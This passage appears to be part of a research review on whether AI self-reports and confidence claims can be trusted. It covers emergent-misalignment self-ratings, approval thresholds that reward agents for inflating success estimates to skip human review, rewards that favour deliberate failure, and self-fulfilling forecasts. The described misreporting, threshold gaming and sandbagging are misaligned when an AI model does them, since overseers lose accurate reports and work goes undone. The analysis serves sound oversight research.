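To measure harmfulness at each stage, a judge model rated ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts, and only the worst answer to each prompt counted. The models also rated themselves in four ways, such as picking one of two labels or giving a number. Both measures run from 0 to 1, but a given number doesn't mean the same thing on each.

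| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 model versions, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.79. Self-ratings of harmfulness rose when the models became harmful and fell after realignment, but in the trivia models they fell much further than harmful behavior did. The two smaller models remained fairly harmful after realignment but described themselves as nearly harmless, so an evaluator relying on their self-ratings would have declared the realignment a success too early.

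In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko found that how well a model's behavior matches its self-description depends on the training data. They trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of a harmful AI system or a description of a safe one. They also counted the questions for which at least one of ten answers was clearly harmful.

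| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, bad medical or extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The bottom three versions also usually failed to identify their harmful answers as their own. When the insecure-code model was given one of its harmful answers and a harmless substitute, it picked the harmful one as its own only 14% of the time, but it recognized 97% of its harmless answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same difference between training sets, but it was smaller.

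The form of the question also mattered. On the averaged self-ratings that Vaugrante and colleagues had used, the three models that chose the safe description scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. An evaluator who compared these ratings before and after training would have seen a warning that they would have missed by asking only for a choice between two descriptions.

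A model may not produce these self-descriptions by examining itself. Weckauff and colleagues point out that if training makes a model act like a malicious assistant, it can describe itself as malicious just by staying in character. The description would still be a useful warning if the training changed it along with the behavior. A preliminary look at the models' internal activity found that the patterns associated with harmful behavior and with self-assessment were nearly independent, which would explain how one can change without the other.

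### When stated preferences predict behavior

Ordinary models' statements can also predict what they do, at least when the behavior closely resembles the question. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in each pair drawn from a set of 72, then observed the models' behavior in separate conversations.

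The models' preferences predicted which entity they would advise a user to donate to, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less (0.57 to 0.83). They were not told to act on their preferences. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions, and the donation prompt included a note that the decision was subjective, which may have led the models to use their preferences.

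The link mostly disappeared when Slama and colleagues measured the quality of the models' work. They told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. The largest effect changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On longer tasks with tools, they found no effect, but these tests were too small to detect a slight one.

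The consistency of a model's statements is a poor guide to how closely its behavior will follow them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used a single ranking of outcomes for each of seven models. These rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices not used to build them, yet the study reports a gap between such preferences and behavior. Blandfort and Pawar add that work linking stated preferences to behavior has lacked a forecast made without consulting the model. If most models prefer the same entities, one model's preferences might predict another model's donation advice almost as well as that model's own preferences do.

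### Large changes and small differences

A model's answers can reflect a large increase in its harmful behavior without showing which situations bring out the harm. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of sessions in four situations, and answers "5%" for each. After harmful training, the rates are 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%, and it answers "60%" for each. Neither version's answers help to rank the situations, because they are the same for all four. If we pool the two versions, the correlation between answers and rates is still above 0.99, because nearly all the variation comes from the training.

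Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of models that differed greatly in harmfulness, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within each model, so the high correlation in the first study is compatible with the low correlations in the second. Models' self-reports may also miss smaller differences between ordinary models. On the test of forbidden tools, every model that Blandfort and Pawar asked directly gave the same near-zero answer in every situation, and these answers averaged 42 percentage points below the measured rates.

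The comparison should depend on the claim. If an evaluator wants to know which situations are riskiest, the model's answers about itself should at least be more accurate than its answers about AI in general and, where they exist, other models' measured rates. If the question is whether training has damaged a model, its answers should be compared with those it gave before the training. A sharp rise after training would be a good reason to investigate, since the original models' self-ratings were close to zero. The absence of a rise would be weak evidence of safety, because three of Weckauff and colleagues' six harmful models still chose the safe description every time.

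Outside forecasts can also help detect damage. Someone who knew the training data contained hundreds of wrong answers, and had read the earlier research, could have predicted the harm without asking the model. Self-ratings would add most when nobody knows the data is bad. An evaluator could test them under that condition by mixing damaged and undamaged models and comparing their self-ratings with the forecasts of an analyst who has seen only the training data.

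## When approval depends on the claim

An engineer might let a coding agent merge its own changes whenever it states at least a 90% chance of success, and send all other changes to a human reviewer. The agent's claim then determines whether it may act alone, and an evaluator also scores the claim for accuracy. If training also rewards the agent for acting alone, an honest claim may no longer bring the highest total reward, even if the accuracy score is strictly proper.

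### How approval changes the best claim

Suppose an agent's true chance of success is p and it states r. Leaving out the part of the Brier penalty that is the same whatever the agent states, its expected payoff is

payoff = −c(r − p)² + a × (chance of approval after stating r).

Here c is the weight on accuracy and a is the value of approval. Both can describe rewards in the agent's training, so the formula can apply whether or not the agent has wishes of its own.

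If the chance of approval equals the stated probability, the slope of the payoff as r changes is −2c(r − p) + a. It reaches zero at

r = p + a/(2c).

With c = 1 and a = 0.1, the agent does best by claiming 5 percentage points more than its true chance. An overseer who knew a and c could subtract those points to recover the true chance, unless it was 95% or higher, because the agent would then always claim 100%.

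A threshold distorts claims differently. Suppose the engineer approves every claim of at least 90%, and c = 1. An agent with a 70% chance can state 70% and go to review, or state 90%, which lowers its expected score by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. It gains by inflating whenever approval is worth more than 0.04. The loss would be only 0.0025 for an agent with an 85% chance, and 0.16 for one with a 50% chance. The agent with a 70% chance never gains by stating 80%, because that lowers its expected score without winning approval. The engineer would therefore see honest claims well below the threshold, a gap just under it and a cluster at exactly 90%.

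Choosing another proper score does not solve the problem. Under a smooth proper score, a slight exaggeration barely lowers the expected score, so the agent gains overall if a slightly higher claim raises the chance of approval. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that adding a smooth payoff for the stated number keeps a strictly proper score strictly proper only if that payoff is constant, which means approval has to ignore the claim. The choice of score does affect the size of the exaggeration. When the chance of approval equals the claim, the log score leads to an exaggeration of roughly a × p(1 − p)/c for small a, which is largest for agents with an even chance of success.

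### The trilemma

The paper's main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, no agent can achieve three goals at once: always choosing the most valuable action, always stating its true chance of success, and always acting without review. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its chance of success and the overseer does not, that the overseer fixes the approval rule first, and that the evaluator scores every claim. It also assumes that on some tasks the most valuable action has a chance of success below the bar.

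The proof is that, on those tasks, an honest agent that chooses the most valuable action states a number below the threshold, so the overseer sends the action to review. With a threshold, an agent can still achieve any two of the goals. It can do its best work honestly and accept some reviews, or do its best work and overstate its chances. It can also switch to a safer version of the task, such as fixing only the simplest part of a bug, if an honest estimate for that version would clear the threshold.

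The theorem is less surprising than its name suggests, because any useful approval threshold will block some work that an honest agent would propose. An agent that goes to review in those cases is doing what the overseer intended. The payoff calculation is more informative, because it shows when the rewards favor overstating.

The theorem also uses a stricter definition of calibration than most tests do. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half its tasks and an 87% chance on the other half. If it states 91% every time, its claims match its overall success rate, so a reliability diagram would show no error. But every task clears the 90% threshold, including the half that should have gone to review. Lovén and colleagues rule this out by requiring the claim to match the chance of success on each task.

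Small exaggerations are hard to detect. If the claimed chance exceeds the true chance by Δ, the number of outcomes an overseer needs grows with 1/Δ². According to a bound in the paper, about 150 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 20 points with a 5% risk of either kind of error. For an inflation of 5 points, the same bound gives about 2,400. Detection is easier when agents inflate their claims to 100%, because a single failure refutes the claim.

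### The 540-configuration experiment

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B, using 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model wrote up to 32 answers to each question, and a program selected the one with the highest score. Each answer lost points for the squared gap between its confidence and the result, and earned a bonus if its confidence reached a set threshold. The researchers varied the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed across 540 configurations.

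The confidence figure was an average of the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote. The researchers had first asked the model to state its confidence, but it gave 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest.

With no bonus, selecting from 32 answers instead of taking the first one halved the Brier score. With the largest bonus, the Brier score of the selected answers was 41% worse than with no bonus. The selected answers also clustered at the bar. On questions where the model's accuracy was below a bar of 70%, about 66% of the answers selected under the bonus had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection. Repeating the experiment with Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B confirmed the same five predictions.

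In this experiment, only the program responded to the bonus. It had access to the correct answers and was designed to pick the answer with the highest payoff. The results show that a model's ordinary answers vary enough for selection to produce inflated confidence, which matters to anyone who selects answers this way. The paper leaves open whether training would have the same effect, and its results are not evidence that a model learns to inflate its claims.

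### Moving the bar

An overseer who can predict the inflation can allow for it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, start from the lowest chance of success at which approval is worthwhile. Suppose that merging a working change without review saves the engineer 30 minutes, while merging a faulty one costs her 70. She gains on average only if the chance of success is above 70%. She should then set the bar where an agent with exactly a 70% chance would lose as much accuracy by reaching it as approval is worth. Under the Brier score, this is

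bar = break-even chance + √(a/c).

With a = 0.04 and c = 1, the bar is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9.

| True chance | Cost of stating 90% | Agent's best claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0900 | 60% | Review |
| 69% | 0.0441 | 69% | Review |
| 71% | 0.0361 | 90% | Approval |
| 80% | 0.0100 | 90% | Approval |
| 95% | No need to state it | 95% | Approval |

The 90% bar therefore lets through exactly the changes with at least a 70% chance of working (at exactly 70%, the agent gains nothing either way). If the engineer had set the bar at 70% and trusted the agents' claims, changes with as little as a 50% chance of working would have passed.

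The decisions are right, but the claims are not calibrated. If true chances between 70% and 90% are equally common, changes with a claim of 90% work only about 80% of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer cannot avoid this by choosing a gentler rule. An approval chance that rises in a straight line with the claim cannot separate good changes from bad ones, so whenever perfect sorting is possible, the best rule gives the system a reason to misstate some chances. The rule need not be a sudden cutoff. In the example, the chance of approval could rise steadily from zero at a claim of 80% to certainty at 90%. If the rise is slightly too gradual, the loss is tiny, because it grows with the cube of the shortfall.

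The overseer doesn't need to know how common easy and hard tasks are, but she does need three other things:

- **The break-even chance.** This comes from her own costs and benefits.
- **The scoring rule.** With the log score and the same a and c, the bar belongs at about 82%.
- **The ratio a/c.** If it is really 0.09 instead of 0.04, the 90% bar admits changes with a 60% chance. If it is 0.01, the bar turns away everything below 80%.

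The third is the hardest to obtain, because the ratio depends on the agent's training, and an engineer using a commercial model may have no way to measure it. The ratio also has to be the same for every task, because a single bar may not sort tasks correctly if approval is worth more on some than on others. The method further assumes that the agent can accurately estimate its own chance of success, but studies of coding agents give little reason to expect this. An agent that estimates its chance at 90% when it is actually 35% will pass the bar without inflating its claim.

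Sometimes no bar is high enough to maintain the cutoff. If a = 0.16 and c = 1, even a bar of 100% admits agents with a 60% chance, since they lose only 0.16 by claiming certainty. Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving such claims only some of the time. Approving 56% of them lowers the expected value of claiming certainty to 0.09, which restores the cutoff at 70%. However, 44% of the good changes then go to review unnecessarily.

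Moving the bar also helps only the person who sets it. A reported "90%" would mislead a colleague who uses it to decide how carefully to monitor a merged change, because the original figure could be anything from 70% to 90%. Nobody can recover that figure by subtracting a constant, which would work under the straight-line rule.

### Forecasts that decide what happens

Economists and computer scientists found related problems while studying decision markets, in which experts earn money for forecasts that guide a choice. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind, and the expert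 earns nothing because the market's number for wind was already right. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns money for correcting solar's number.

The lie benefits the forecaster because the company never learns what the rejected option would have done. Othman and Sandholm first noted this problem in 2010 and showed that no deterministic rule for choosing an option based on a single expert's forecasts can make honesty the expert's strictly best strategy.

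A similar gap appears if an engineer scores an agent's claims only on the changes she merges without review. An agent with a 90% chance of success expects a Brier penalty of 0.09 if it states 90% and she merges the change, but no penalty if it states 89% and the change goes to review. If approval is worth less than 0.09 to the agent, it does better by understating its chances.

Chen and colleagues show that choosing partly at random can restore the expert's incentive to be honest. The company has to give every option some chance of selection and divide the expert's score by the chance of the option it selects. If it picks its favorite 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time, the score for a forecast about the other option is multiplied by 20 when that option is selected. The expert's expected score is then the same as if the company had tried both. But 1 time in 20, the company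 has to choose the option that looks worse.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's outcome, so that the decision need not be random. For a coding agent, the proxy could be results on hidden tests, because an evaluator can run them on every change, whether or not it is merged.

These methods deal with missing outcomes, but Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which option is chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who do care, and proposes payments that cancel their stake in the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma take their payoff formula from that work.

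Asking for advice as well as a forecast creates another conflict. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) considers an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, when the client always follows the recommendation. If the expert is paid only for the accuracy of the prediction, the expert should recommend whatever is easiest to predict. A coding agent scored this way would do better to recommend a fix that is certain to fail, with an expected Brier penalty of zero, than one with a 70% chance of working, with an expected penalty of 0.21.

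Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving the expert a stake in success. Suppose the client offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if the recommended fix works, priced at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. An expert that thinks the fix has a 70% chance of working expects to profit from the shares that cost less than 70 cents. Buying them reveals its estimate, and it can expect to earn more by recommending a better fix. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such schemes can reveal the expected value of the recommended action, but that no scheme can strictly reward accurate reports of further details, such as how variable the result is, without sometimes encouraging bad recommendations.

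The shares do not solve the engineer's problem if she rejects low claims. If she requires a claim of at least 90%, an agent with a 70% chance of success earns nothing by honestly claiming 70%. If it instead buys every share priced up to 90 cents, it gets approved and has an expected profit of about $22.

### Weighing the remedies

**Committing to a rule in advance.** Announcing a threshold in advance does not prevent inflated claims, because the trilemma already assumes that the overseer does this. Lovén and colleagues propose a stronger commitment, in which the overseer fixes a list of actions the agent may take alone, requires honest claims, and has a competent person handle everything that is off the list or below the threshold. A verifier blocks any departure from these rules, but the paper assumes this enforcement without explaining how to achieve it. To recognize a false claim about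 a single task, the verifier would have to know the agent's true chance of success, and the overseer could then use that number directly.

A simpler version is to base approval on the list alone. The engineer might allow the agent to correct documentation but never to change the login service, whatever it claims. The agent then gains nothing by inflating its claims, though they no longer help her choose between two changes of the same kind. She can extend the list as measured success rates improve.

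**A different system can make the forecast.** A separate critic has no incentive to inflate the forecast if its training rewards only accuracy. This is probably the most practical remedy when the agent's rewards are unknown. But the critic needs the same information as the agent, and removing the incentive does not make it accurate. Kaddour and colleagues tested reviewers that were separate from the agents doing the work, and the reviewers still overestimated success by a wide margin.

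Average accuracy can also hide a critic's mistakes. Lovén and colleagues note that the share of tasks a critic puts on the wrong side of the bar grows in proportion to its typical error, while the Brier penalty grows with the square of that error. An error of 5 points barely affects the Brier score, but it can push a task with an 86% chance over a 90% bar. An evaluator should therefore measure both the critic's average score and how often it approves bad work.

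**Random audits.** When checking every outcome is too expensive, an evaluator can check a random sample and raise the penalties to compensate. If only 10% of claims are scored, the expected extra penalty for stating 90% instead of 70% falls from 0.04 to 0.004. Multiplying each penalty by 10 restores it to 0.04. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who grades one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly only if any question might be graded and the less likely ones count for more.

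The agent still gains from approval after this correction. Lovén and colleagues note that the randomized method can't be used when the benefit comes from the task itself rather than from a payment the overseer controls. Audits can still make inflation less attractive. Under a threshold, agents benefit from inflating if their true chance is within √(a/c) of the threshold, so quadrupling the penalty for inaccuracy halves that range. In the example, this would stop agents with a 75% chance from inflating, but not those with an 85% chance.

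The most direct remedy is to stop approval from affecting the rewards that train the claim. A developer could run hidden tests on every change proposed during training and reward working code equally whether the agent merged it alone or sent it to review. A separate reward for the claim would depend only on its accuracy. Scoring the claim separately is not enough if the agent can earn the task reward only after approval, because the claim then still determines whether the agent can earn that reward.

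Lovén and Tarkoma describe an equivalent method, which subtracts exactly a from the agent's reward for each approval. This cancels the value of approval, so honesty is again the agent's best strategy and the engineer can set the bar at 70%. She would approve the same claims as with the adjusted bar of 90%, so the subtraction is worthwhile mainly when other people rely on the reported number. It also requires control over the agent's rewards, which the developer has but most users don't.

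### Do models respond to approval rules?

The proofs establish which claims earn the highest payoff, but a model might not find them, or its training might not contain the two rewards. Lovén and colleagues examine one part of this question mathematically. Suppose an agent's claims vary randomly and symmetrically around an average, and training shifts that average toward claims that earn more. At the honest average, the Brier score penalizes upward and downward errors equally, but upward errors win approval more often, so training pushes the average up.

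This result depends on the variation being symmetrical. The paper gives a counterexample where claims must stay between 0% and 100%, the true chance is 20% and the approval threshold is 70%. For some values of approval, training then pushes claims down, even though claiming 70% would bring a higher reward. A sharp threshold can also keep an agent honest by accident, because an agent that tries only slightly higher claims gains nothing from them and may never discover that a large exaggeration would increase its reward.

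There is much less evidence from deployed models. Many models overstate their chances, but they do so in tests without an approval rule, so overconfidence alone does not show that approval caused it. Lovén and colleagues cite as support from deployment a study of 3,075 people in which a majority of users came to prefer sycophantic AI. The finding suggests users may reward flattery, which is different from a model raising its stated confidence to pass a threshold.

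Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning each task an approval bar of 73% or 87%, telling the agent which one applies, and checking whether its claims cluster just above that number. General overconfidence would not change with the bar, and using unusual numbers would keep the effect from being confused with models' habit of stating 90% or 95%. But this would only test how the agent reacts to the prompt. To find out whether training teaches models to inflate their claims, researchers would have to train copies of the same model under different bars and compare their claims on the same tasks.

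## Rewarding accuracy when the system controls the outcome

A weather forecaster can improve her score only by forecasting better, because she can't affect the weather. An agent that forecasts the success of its own work can also improve its score by changing the outcome. It can deliberately write a fix that won't work, just as an agent scored on its advice can recommend one. If the agent has a 60% chance of fixing a bug, trying to fix it and stating 60% gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.24, while failing on purpose and stating 0% gives a penalty of zero. The engineer is left with an unfixed bug even though the agent's claim, unlike one inflated to win approval, is perfectly accurate.

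Forecasts of conduct have the same problem. An agent that breaks a rule in every session and forecasts 100% scores as well as one that never breaks it and forecasts 0%. An agent that breaks it in 20% of sessions and forecasts 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16, which it could eliminate by always or never breaking the rule and forecasting accordingly. Every strictly proper score has this weakness to some degree, because an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the true probability and is therefore highest at 0 or 1. The weakness is harmless if an evaluator only measures the agent, but it matters when a developer uses the score as a reward in training.

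### Paying for success as well as accuracy

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept this reward and subtracted the Brier penalty. If y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and r is the stated probability, then

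reward = y − (r − y)².

For an agent whose true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

p − [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (r − p)².

The second term is zero only if the agent states its true chance of success, so honesty still gives the highest expected score. An honest agent expects p², which rises with p. The agent with a 60% chance expects 0.36 if it tries and 0 if it fails on purpose, and it would expect 0.49 if it could raise its chance to 70%.

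Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, once on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs (HotpotQA) and once on math problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Success only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | | Success and accuracy of claim | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
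| | Six other tests | Success only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| | | Success and accuracy of claim | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Success only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| | | Success and accuracy of claim | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| | Five other tests | Success only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | | Success and accuracy of claim | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The first row is what we would expect from a model that claims 100% confidence in nearly every answer. The new reward removed most of that overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. It improved discrimination less, since always stating 62% would have scored about 0.235 on HotpotQA, not much worse than the model's 0.21. On unfamiliar tests the claims were still poorly calibrated, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

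Training improved calibration more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues asked the success-only model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

### Which rewards invite deliberate failure

The Brier penalty works in this formula partly because it can never exceed 1, the value of a right answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general condition. Let f(r) be the reward for succeeding after stating r, and g(r) the reward for failing. For honesty to be optimal, f must rise and g must fall as r increases, with slopes in the ratio 1 − r to r. An honest agent's expected reward is p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), and under this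 condition its slope works out to

f(p) − g(p).

The agent gains from a higher chance of success as long as success scores higher than failure at the same stated probability. The score for success, f, rises with the stated probability and the score for failure, g, falls, so the difference is smallest at the lowest possible claim. A developer therefore only has to check that an agent that states 0% would score at least as high by succeeding as by failing.

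The Brier score alone fails this check, because after an agent claims a 0% chance of success, succeeding brings a penalty of 1 and failing brings none. A bonus of 1 for success makes the two outcomes equal, which is just enough to pass. If the Brier penalty has twice the weight, that bonus is too small. With the log score, no fixed bonus is large enough, because the penalty for succeeding after a claim of 0% is infinite. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. Under all five rewards, an agent that fails on purpose and states a probability at or very near 0% gets about zero.

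| Reward | 40% chance of success | 60% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Brier score only | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Success, minus the Brier penalty | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Success, minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Success, minus the log penalty | −0.27 | −0.07 |

A negative entry means the agent does better by failing. This happens on tasks with less than a 50% chance of success under a doubled Brier penalty, and less than about 65% under the log penalty.

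Tan and colleagues then trained small models with these rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Success, minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Success, minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
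| Success, minus the log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the calculation predicts. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The scoring counted this as a wrong answer, although a user might prefer it to a guess when the question lacks the paragraphs needed to answer it. A developer who wants a model to decline such questions has to decide separately how to score declining.

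The calculation shows when a reward favors failure, but not whether a model will learn to fail during training. On one set of mathematics problems (BigMath), doubling the penalty lowered accuracy on hard problems only from 32.3% to 31.9%. On another (DeepMath-103K), the same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level, even on easy problems that the model could otherwise solve about half the time. A reward that seems harmless on one set of problems may therefore cause deliberate failure on another.

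Passing the check does not guarantee good training either. One reward that passed produced 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% for rewarding success alone. Developers who prefer the log score can make it safe by reducing its weight and limiting how close claims can be to 0% or 100%. The version that Tan and colleagues tested allowed no claim below 1 in 203, and it did not reduce accuracy.

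### The same reward from a user's point of view

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from what users want and arrives at the formula of success minus the Brier penalty. Some users would accept any guess, while others want an answer only if it is almost certainly right. Under "behavioral calibration", a model answers when its chance of being right is above the user's threshold t, and otherwise declines. A right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). With a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer scores −4, so answering scores better on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above 80%.

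Wu and colleagues first wrote a random threshold into each training prompt, but the threshold barely affected the model's refusals, and the model declined too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty. They then had the model always answer and state its confidence, and calculated the reward it would have received at each threshold if it had declined whenever its confidence fell below that threshold. After a rescaling that keeps the penalties finite, the average over all thresholds equals the reward that Damani and colleagues used, because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. A developer whose users mostly need near-certainty could give high thresholds more weight.

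Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, it had a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.518 after training on success alone. The model solved 39.5% of the problems. Always stating that rate would have given a worse score, 0.239, so the model's claims did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the same model answered only 5.8% of questions correctly. Its Brier score was 0.341, much better than the original model's 0.762 but far worse than the score of about 0.055 it would have earned by stating 6% confidence in every answer. Wu and colleagues take the improvement over the original model as evidence that calibration is a transferable skill, and note that the result rivals those of much larger models. The trained model did rank its answers better (its AUROC rose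 from 0.56 to 0.70), but its confidence remained far too high for questions of this kind.

### From correct answers to good conduct

For safety, the equivalent condition is that good conduct must earn more than bad conduct that the agent predicted well. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability v and honestly says so. If a session without a violation earns a bonus B, and the Brier penalty has a weight of 1, the expected reward is

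B(1 − v) − v(1 − v) = (1 − v)(B − v).

With B = 1, the expected score is (1 − v)², which falls steadily as violations become more common. With B = 0.5, an agent that breaks the rule in 75% of sessions has an expected score of −0.06, which it could raise to zero by breaking the rule every time.

If breaking the rule also helps the agent finish its task, the bonus has to offset that gain as well. For an extra task reward of 0.3, B must be at least 1.3. The reason is clearest when the agent gives its forecast before the session. If it has forecast a violation with certainty and then behaves well, it incurs the full accuracy penalty and loses the extra task reward. Good behavior has to be worth more than both together, or the agent has an incentive to break the rule as it forecast.

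The bonus and the forecast both depend on the violations the developer detects. If a monitor catches 80% of violations, an agent that breaks the rule every time gets its best accuracy score by forecasting 80%, which is how often it will be caught.

A developer could also apply the accuracy reward only to the words that state the forecast and a separate reward to the actions. The accuracy reward would then no longer directly reinforce predictable misconduct. But the same model produces the words and the actions, so training one can still alter the other.

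### Forecasts that change what happens

Even a forecaster that takes no other action can influence the outcome through the people who read its forecast. This is a performative forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if a run looks likely. After a forecast of r, the chance of a run is

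r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% equal the probability of a run that results from announcing them. Oesterheld and colleagues call these fixed points and treat them as the honest forecasts. A forecast of 10% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. A forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected penalty of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. The AI therefore scores best by announcing that a run is certain, although that forecast is slightly inaccurate and helps to cause the run.

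They prove that no strictly proper score avoids this in general. For every such score there are situations with a single accurate forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under the Brier score, when each extra point in the forecast changes the true chance by a constant α points, the best forecast is either at an end of the scale or overshoots the true chance by

α × (forecast − 50%).

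Suppose an engineer gives more help with changes that look promising, so that each percentage point in the agent's claimed chance of success adds 0.2 percentage points to the true chance, and a claim of 60% would be exactly right. The agent scores best by claiming 63.3%, which makes the true chance 60.7%. If each point adds 0.5 points instead, the agent scores best by claiming 100%, and the true chance is 80%. This effect is small when the engineer hardly reacts to the claims.

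For yes-or-no forecasts, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the right scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. However, such a rule must penalize errors at some probabilities far more than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

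A more practical remedy is to train the forecaster on outcomes that its earlier forecasts have already produced, treating those outcomes as fixed. The forecaster then gets no reward for steering events, and repeating the process leads to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions. The result may still be a bad one. In the bank example, the forecast settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above.

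*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) considers forecasts that guide a choice. For example, an intensive care unit might give extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Suppose one type of patient has a 90% risk with ordinary care and a 20% risk with extra care. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best expected Brier score, because the patient then gets ordinary care and probably dies, as the forecast suggested. Asking for a separate forecast under each kind of care, and scoring only the one for the care given, doesn't solve the problem. An honest forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.16, because the patient would get extra care. A forecaster that falsely claimed a 95% risk with extra care could make the unit withhold that care, which would lower its expected penalty to 0.09.

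Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the other. If the patient's fate becomes easier to predict, both forecasters benefit equally, so neither gains an advantage. The unit also uses the more favorable forecast for each kind of care, so a lie fails if the other forecaster is honest. If the honest forecaster says 95% and the liar says 20%, the patient gets extra care and the liar scores about 0.56 worse. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can make honesty optimal while ensuring that the preferred action is always selected.

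In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, forecasters trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, because they steered the choice toward actions with predictable results. Competition prevented this steering and reduced it in models that had already learned it. The proofs assume that both forecasters have the same information, but competition still worked in the simulation when their predictions differed slightly.

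That assumption makes the method unsuitable for an agent that carries out the task itself. If the agent secretly decides to fail and predicts a 0% chance of success, while its rival predicts 60%, the agent wins by 0.36. Competition would reward deliberate failure more than the Brier score alone does. The method is better suited to two forecasters that predict the agent's behavior but take no part in the task.

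### Training a model to describe itself

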